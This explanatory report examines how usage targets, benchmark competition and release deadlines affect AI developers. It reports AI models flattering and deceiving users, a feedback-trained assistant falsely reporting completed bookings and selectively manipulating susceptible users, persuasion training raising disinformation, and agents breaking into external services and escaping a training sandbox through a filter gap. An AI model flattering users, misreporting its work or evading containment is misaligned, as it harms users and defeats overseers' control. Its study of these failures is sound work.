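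The inference is still fairly good. The goal "to lead" doesn't specify a test, so staff are free to find one on which they can lead. If Llama 4 really was behind in reasoning and mathematics, Arena was the obvious place to look, because its voters often judge a conversation by how pleasant it is. The score of 1417 there gave Meta second place and a plausible claim to the best open model. But Meta's main AI product is a chatbot inside WhatsApp and Instagram, so it might well have built a chattier Maverick without any pressure from above.

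Haste could explain part of the affair. Lambert found signs in Meta's public code that the company had brought the launch forward from Monday 7 April, and The Information concluded that Meta might have rushed it. Asked about the Saturday launch, Zuckerberg said the models were ready. A rush would account for the unstable early versions and for how little testing Meta published on long documents, a headline feature. It is a weaker explanation for the 1417 Arena score. If the "03-26" in the Arena model's name is a date, as such numbers usually are, Meta had the tuned version ten days before the launch, which was enough time to describe it more clearly. A team that rushes because its chief executive wants to catch up is also under pressure to meet a target, so the two explanations partly overlap.

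Poor communication is a more plausible explanation than Meta's critics allow. The engineers who named the model "Experimental" were hardly trying to hide what it was, and large companies often have different groups write the footnotes and the opening points. But somebody decided to list a score from an unavailable model among the main reasons to download an available one. Wanting a high number on the page would be enough to explain that decision, without any bad faith. A goal like Zuckerberg's would be most likely to have an effect there.

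The defence that everyone does it is true of private testing. Google did it too, and The Decoder thought other developers probably tuned their models for voters in similar ways. It is less clear how many advertised a score for one model while releasing another. If that was also common, Zuckerberg's particular goal would matter less, because a company with a calmer chief executive might have published much the same chart. Pressure could still be the cause, since all these companies were competing for the same few places at the top of the same list.

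## How did usage targets lead to a flattering ChatGPT?

Meta tuned a model to please Arena's voters, and outsiders noticed because they could download the public version and compare the two. Tuning a chatbot to please a company's own customers is harder to catch, because those customers receive the same model they voted for. In April 2025, the month Meta launched Llama 4, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

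Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had a rule against it in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, which says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune noted at the time. The flattery came from ordinary product decisions. OpenAI wanted people to return to ChatGPT and compared new versions partly by how many did. It also trained its models on the answers people liked, and people tend to like agreement.

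### How return rates became a yardstick

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial, because researchers had previously cared about whether their demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Neither this share nor a count of daily users can show whether people came back for good answers or for pleasant company.

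OpenAI had also been training its models on users' choices for some time. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article describing the method. ChatGPT asked users to choose the better of two answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned the choices into training data. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on Arena. Singh and colleagues later saw the same pattern when they trained a small model on Arena data.

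GPT-4o also brought people back. OpenAI showed the model's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards and celebrated it at staff meetings. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them.

### How approval gets into a model

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

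A made-up example shows why the weights matter. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The main reward signal, which measures quality, gives them 0.9 and 0.7. Users' approval gives them 0.6 and 0.95. If w is the weight on approval,

candid answer = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w

flattering answer = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.95w

| Weight on users' approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
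|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Training favours candour when users' approval has a weight of 0.2, but it favours flattery when the weight is above about 0.36, even though the definition of a good answer hasn't changed. A team that raised the weight a little at a time could see nothing wrong for several updates and then a sudden shift to flattery.

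### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For the next one, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish how much weight each signal had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the staff who investigated found OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

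Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing what the groups did. A version called HH performed best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees.

HH also passed the offline tests, in which OpenAI runs a model on fixed sets of questions before release. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but HH's problem was how it treated well-meaning ones. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although researchers had described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

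The objections came from people who talked to the model, a stage of testing OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, was in charge of it. A member of the team told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and that the company released it anyway because the users who tried it had responded well.

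The two accounts differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but OpenAI's explanation would then understate what its staff knew.

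OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon posted examples of the flattery. ChatGPT told one user that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a user for speaking the truth after the user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

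That version, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. This choice may be better evidence of the company's priorities than the launch of HH, because the executives knew about the problem by then. GG was less sycophantic than HH, and the executives were weighing a known harm against real benefits to users, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

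### Where OpenAI could have stopped it

| Step | What could have stopped the flattery | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Return rates as a measure of success | A second measure that flattery would not improve, such as whether people still valued the advice a month later | Relied on "short-term feedback", as its first explanation put it |
| Users' approval in training | A cap on its weight, and tests of all the changes together | Tested many adjustments separately, then combined them |
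| Offline tests | A test for sycophancy | Was still developing one |
| A/B tests | Longer trials, with a close look at vulnerable users | Looked at averages from a small share of users |
| Launch decision | A rule that testers' objections could block a release | Overrode them because the numbers were good |

The last step, holding back the personality update, would have been the easiest, since it would have done OpenAI little harm and required no new test. But the testers' impression conflicted with several favourable numbers, and there was no rule for how much weight to give an impression.

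OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

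### Flattery without a usage target

The return rate was not the only cause. The thumbs-up signal that changed how the model was trained measures users' approval, and a company with no interest in daily users might have added it too. HH would also have won its A/B tests if they had measured only users' preferences. The usage target may only have made executives more willing to accept a result they already had other reasons to like.

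Models also flatter people when nobody has trained them on customers' clicks. A Georgetown Law brief cites a 2023 Anthropic study, which found that the automated judges developers train to imitate human preferences often chose a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one. Those preferences came from people who rated answers for developers, so they didn't reflect whether customers kept using a product. The same brief cites research suggesting that larger models are more sycophantic. Some of the tendency may come from the text that models first learn from, since people also flatter each other in writing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the share that comes from reinforcement learning as still somewhat unclear.

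A usage target probably matters more once a company finds that its model is too flattering. The company then has to decide how much popularity to give up to fix it, and leaders with a target for returning users see that loss every day.

### Models that learn to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested how much training on users' feedback could change a model's behavior. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training and had it talk with simulated users played by another AI model. The simulated users rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model. The conversations covered therapy, booking a trip, advice on risky choices and politics.

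Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant could not complete bookings because its tool had an error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from the information it had about them, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else sound advice.

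An ordinary A/B test could miss this or even count it in the model's favour. If 2% of users are susceptible and the share of them who give a thumbs-up rises from 30% to 90%, while everyone else's ratings stay the same, the overall thumbs-up rate rises by 1.2 percentage points, which looks like a modest improvement.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the therapy model even when they made up 75% of the training data, although they improved its scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task, the assistant switched from lying about bookings to trying to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared.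 So the sycophancy test OpenAI promised might catch another HH but miss a model that flatters only a few people.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers described the susceptible ones as gullible or overdependent. Real people give weaker clues that they are susceptible. But ChatGPT's memory gives the model information about each person, and OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

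### Models tuned to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied persuasion. They had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. They then compared the trained models with the originals and asked GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. In one of their two training methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. These are its results:

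| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Type of false content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
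| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In the last row, Llama became more popular and more accurate. The best-known result, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.66% to 4.79% in the fifth row. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

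The gains in popularity were partly real, since people shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases. The experiment suggests that competing for an audience usually makes a model less honest, though the effect is small in most results and varies by model.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measures how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and reports that they did so 49% more often than people. This figure seems to be an average of the gaps, in percentage points, on three sets of questions. One set widened the gap because it used Reddit posts whose posters the community had already judged to be in the wrong, which made the human rate zero by construction. The models still sided with the posters 51% of the time.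 They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Seven of the 11 were open-weight models, so their developers see only part of how people use them.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. The flattered group rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, making the chatbot sound less human did not reduce these effects, so changing a model's tone may not help much if it still takes the user's side.

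Participants trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a 9% difference in rated quality. They argue that this preference gives developers little incentive to reduce sycophancy. Participants also rated flattering and candid answers as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026), so asking users whether a chatbot is biased wouldn't reveal the problem.

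These experiments measured people's intentions just after one conversation. They didn't track whether participants actually apologised or kept returning to the chatbot for months. The 9% difference is still enough to matter in an A/B test, where a company may choose between versions based on much smaller differences.

### OpenAI's reply and its figures on distress

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It also said the company paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. A spokesperson described the aim to the Times as "healthy engagement".

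A target for time spent rewards long conversations, so a chatbot that solves a problem in two minutes would do badly on it, whereas a return rate doesn't penalise short visits. But the flattering version had the higher return rate, so OpenAI was defending a measure that had misled it four months earlier.

OpenAI also had a reason to doubt that more use was always good. In a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a company that judges success by how often people use its product will count some of the people who are doing worst among its greatest successes.

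Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before HH's release, so that update can't explain his case. His parents sued OpenAI, which denies responsibility. OpenAI has also argued that it is unclear how much AI contributes to such crises and how many of those affected would have become ill anyway.

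In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1.2 million (0.15%) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the same share showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. If nobody belongs to more than one group, the three add up to about three million people, the total given in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These are counts of distressed users, and they can't show how many ChatGPT made worse. OpenAI took the sample after replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, so there is no equivalent count for the months when the default model was most flattering.

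OpenAI reported that with GPT-5, the share of sycophantic answers to questions designed to provoke flattery fell from 14.5% to under 6%. A Stanford team working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. In October, OpenAI said a further change had led to 65% fewer answers that broke its mental health guidelines.

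Many users hated GPT-5. They found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o, the more flattering model, for paying subscribers.

### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI ranks its internal emergencies as yellow, orange or red, according to Quartz. In the spring of 2025 it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more staff to the problem. In October Turley declared another, this time because of competition. He told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The linked memo included a goal to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

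A team could reach that goal without attracting any new customers. If the average user opened ChatGPT four days a week, raising that to 4.2 would be enough. Better answers would help, and so would a warmer personality. In his message, Turley had just named the lack of connection as the problem. OpenAI let users choose a friendlier tone that month. The Times did not report that anyone proposed bringing back the flattery.

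Altman's "code red" memo followed on 1 December. Employees had seen such alarms before, as OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Bloomberg in *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). This memo was unusual in the method it recommended. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the full article, which Low reproduces, he linked this directly to rankings, writing that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena". He also asked for more personalisation.

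OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep users' feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. This is a reasonable answer, because the worked example above has a safe range of weights as well as a dangerous one. Discarding the feedback would also lose useful information, since a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong. But the staff who set the weight on feedback were now working under the chief executive's emergency order to win more votes, and outsiders can't see what weight they chose.

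### xAI's measure of time spent

xAI chose the measure that OpenAI had disclaimed. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, report that Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. It measured how long people spent talking to Grok. He already favoured this way of counting at his social network, X. In January 2024 he published a graph showing that users spent 360.7 billion seconds there, on a seven-day average, as Robison (2024) reported in Fortune.

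OpenAI's flattery came from training, but xAI wrote some flattery into its product's instructions. In the summer of 2025, xAI released Ani, a sexualised companion character. The Post obtained instructions telling the chatbot to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "undivided adoration". Another companion's instructions told it to toss in a fun question or a random story "if the convo stalls". These instructions suggest that xAI wanted to keep people talking.

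For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people, according to the Post's sources. In January 2026 Grok produced a wave of sexualised images of real women, which led to investigations in California, Britain and the European Union. Meanwhile, daily downloads of the app rose by 72% compared with the same part of December, and Musk boasted about its place in the app rankings. The Post's evidence that the metric caused these decisions is mostly their timing and the accounts of former employees, and Musk liked to provoke people long before he measured usage in seconds. Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions.

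### Usage goals and advertising in late 2026

OpenAI missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* (Jin, 2026), but ChatGPT has since passed that number. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, having said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That ended the clearest case of sycophancy, but there is little independent evidence on how much the newest models flatter users. The *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues, published in March 2026, tested models of GPT-4o's generation.

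Brockman's memo of December 2026 made revenue the main goal, which seems to reduce the pressure to chase daily users for their own sake. But OpenAI has shown advertisements in ChatGPT since February, and advertisers pay only when people see them. When it announced the advertisements, the company promised not to optimise for time spent and to keep advertisements from influencing answers, but neither promise rules out a model that flatters people so that they return the next day.

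So far, the advertising money at stake is small. ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue of $3 billion comes to less than $3 a year for each of the 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. If visits rose by 5% and advertising revenue rose with them, OpenAI would gain about $150 million a year, or 0.3% of its run-rate revenue. A single $20-a-month subscription brings in about as much as 90 non-paying users. For now, OpenAI may have a stronger commercial reason to make people fond enough of a model to pay for it, as some of GPT-4o's users were. Advertising would become a stronger reason to flatter people if OpenAI came to depend on it as Meta does.

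## Do release deadlines cut into safety testing?

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some of its own testers had doubts. A launch date can also harm testing before it starts, if a company sets the date first and gives its testers whatever time is left. Outsiders rarely see this because companies publish a model's release date but not the date testing began.

### How often new models appear

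Companies also release previews, small models and unannounced updates, so any count of releases depends on which ones are included. The table covers only models that were among a company's most capable when it released them, which leaves out Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.

| Company and period | Releases | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to August 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August) | 81 days |
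| OpenAI, August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 (by July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 56 days |
| Anthropic, February to November 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 68 days |
| Anthropic, November 2025 to November 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April), a safer Mythos (June), Opus 5 (by early September), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | 50 days |
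| Google, February 2025 to February 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), 2.5 Pro (25 March), 3 Pro (18 November), 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 126 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both sped up their releases. Many of the newer releases are smaller steps, and a small change to a model may need less testing. But whole generations also arrive faster. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The gaps between Google's releases range from 48 to 238 days, with no clear trend.

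Rivals may influence each other's release dates. Three of OpenAI's ten releases in the table came within two days of one of Anthropic's (in August 2025, February 2026 and September 2026). If the companies chose their dates independently, about one such pair would be expected by chance. With so few releases, this is only weak evidence, but a team that wants to answer a rival's launch has little room to extend its tests.

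### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff and people working for outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with later models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks. These articles all summarise the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate each other.

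OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, which describes what OpenAI intends to do but not how long testers had. A former employee told the newsletter that safety work was so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

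Testing each model for six months would be hard to sustain at OpenAI's current pace of one release every 56 days, because the company would always have at least three models in testing.

The defence based on automation is plausible, and Anthropic has published some evidence for it. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it reached the goal in October, nearly three months early, after a comparison with bounties that had run for almost five months. If such a system works much faster than the bounty hunters, a company could do more testing in a shorter period. But Anthropic itself judged the comparison, and success is easy to recognise in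 this kind of test.

Automated tests can check for a known failure thousands of times overnight, but they help less with failures that nobody has thought of. In July 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), so OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned.

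Suppose a full programme of tests takes 26 weeks, and automation makes four-fifths of it 20 times faster. That part shrinks from about 21 weeks to one, but the slow remainder, such as waiting for outside experts to study the model, still takes five, so the whole programme takes about six. A company that allows one week must have dropped most of the slow part, done it on an earlier version of the model or put it off until after the launch. Testing an earlier version is a sensible way to save time if the company changes the model little afterwards.

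Testing too often can also make the tests less thorough. Anthropic's policy once required a full assessment every three months, which the company found "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now publishes a broad Risk Report every three to six months, and at its present pace it releases two to four models between reports. It has promised a separate analysis if one of them is significantly more capable than the models it has already assessed.

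### Outside testers and late documents

Outside evaluators now see more than they did in 2025, but their conclusions can arrive late. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers a Risk Report at about the same time as its board and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. The company hopes the outside review will eventually finish before the board's.

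On 14 August 2026 Anthropic used a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on 20 October, seven weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. METR thought the risk was probably low, as Anthropic claimed. But it had also seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and they suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

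Companies have also released models before publishing their safety results. OpenAI launched its deep research agent in February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. Google took about as long to publish a model card, its equivalent document, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. These delays leave customers using a model before outsiders can check the results, though a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late. Anthropic was prompter with Mythos 5.2, whose system card was dated 9 November 2026. By 12 November, Zinner (2026) had called the model the company's newest released model in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

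### Clauses about rivals

A company that can't finish the required safety work before a release deadline might relax the requirement instead of delaying the release. Some safety frameworks allow this if a competitor has behaved worse.

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributes the clause to growing competitive pressure.

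OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU's AI Act. A clause in a voluntary policy can't cancel a legal duty, so it could relax only the precautions that go beyond the law.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked the required safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic lists precautions that the whole industry should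 take but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The policy still promises a delay in two situations. Both concern models that Anthropic calls highly capable, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress by automating research:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
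|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No delay, though it would "strongly consider" one |

The third situation is the most likely, since several companies are close together and their safety practices differ. It is also the one in which an unconditional promise would have hurt Anthropic most. As a check, the policy requires the board and the trust that elects most of its directors to explicitly approve the decision if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to what its rivals do.

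These promises became less hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner notes that Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and did not think Mythos 5.2 had reached the threshold.

Google made a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

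The companies reasonably argue that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan attacks, withholding a second model prevents few attacks. But this holds only after one company has released such a model, and the clauses reduce the disadvantages of being first. Without them, a developer with poor safeguards would stand out more and might have to compete with stricter products that customers trusted. The clauses also make it harder for a tester to delay a launch, because colleagues can reply that the requirement is negotiable.

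No company has publicly invoked its clause so far. A company that quietly relaxed its rules would be breaking its promise to announce the change, so outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak.

### When the date gave way

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training for safety reasons.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Trigger | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
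| April to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos | The model's ability to hack | About two months without general sales |
| July | OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed | Not published |
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of some training, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra was a critical cyber risk | Unspecified costs and delays to research |
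| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Risk of unauthorised behaviour | Not published |
| 30 November | Anthropic: its next frontier model | Safeguards against hacking not yet strong enough | At least six weeks |

Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected partners, then released a safer version to the public in June. An Anthropic product executive called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

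OpenAI's August pause followed a security test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also entered four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Smaller training runs went on after that, and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Its only figure is for monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, and much less than 20% of OpenAI's total.

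The pause delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities and released it on 3 September, 27 days later.

The September halt suggests that the August measures had not gone far enough. Under those measures, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity and to stop the activity if staff could not clear it within another 30. In September an agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the agent had found a gap in the filter that controls which web addresses a program can look up. OpenAI had said in August that it was still moving many workloads to safer environments, so it had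 set the standards before it could reliably meet them.

News reports differ on what triggered the September halt. The Associated Press, in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. TechSpot, citing OpenAI's incident report, linked the halt to the separate escape on 20 September. The dates fit TechSpot's account better, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the halt began on 20 September. The public learned of the halt five days later.

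OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. While training was still on hold, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training of this kind (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). In October it described how it had moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out, and the models found some, including new paths to the internet (*Securing our frontier model training environment*).

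*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before launch because of its researchers' concerns about the model's behaviour. It quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had let good A/B tests outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. This time it acted on the doubts, but a model that hacks websites is a much more obvious danger to the company than one that flatters people.

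Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei might extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause on the general release of all new advanced models. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes principles for AI legislation.

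### What the delays cost

A delay costs a company only the extra sales the new model would have brought, since the old models keep selling. Suppose Anthropic's next model would raise its annual revenue by $10 billion, about as much as its run rate grew in October. A six-week delay would then cost about $1.2 billion. That is a lot of money, but investors seem to have stayed calm, as the shares were still well above their offer price in early December.

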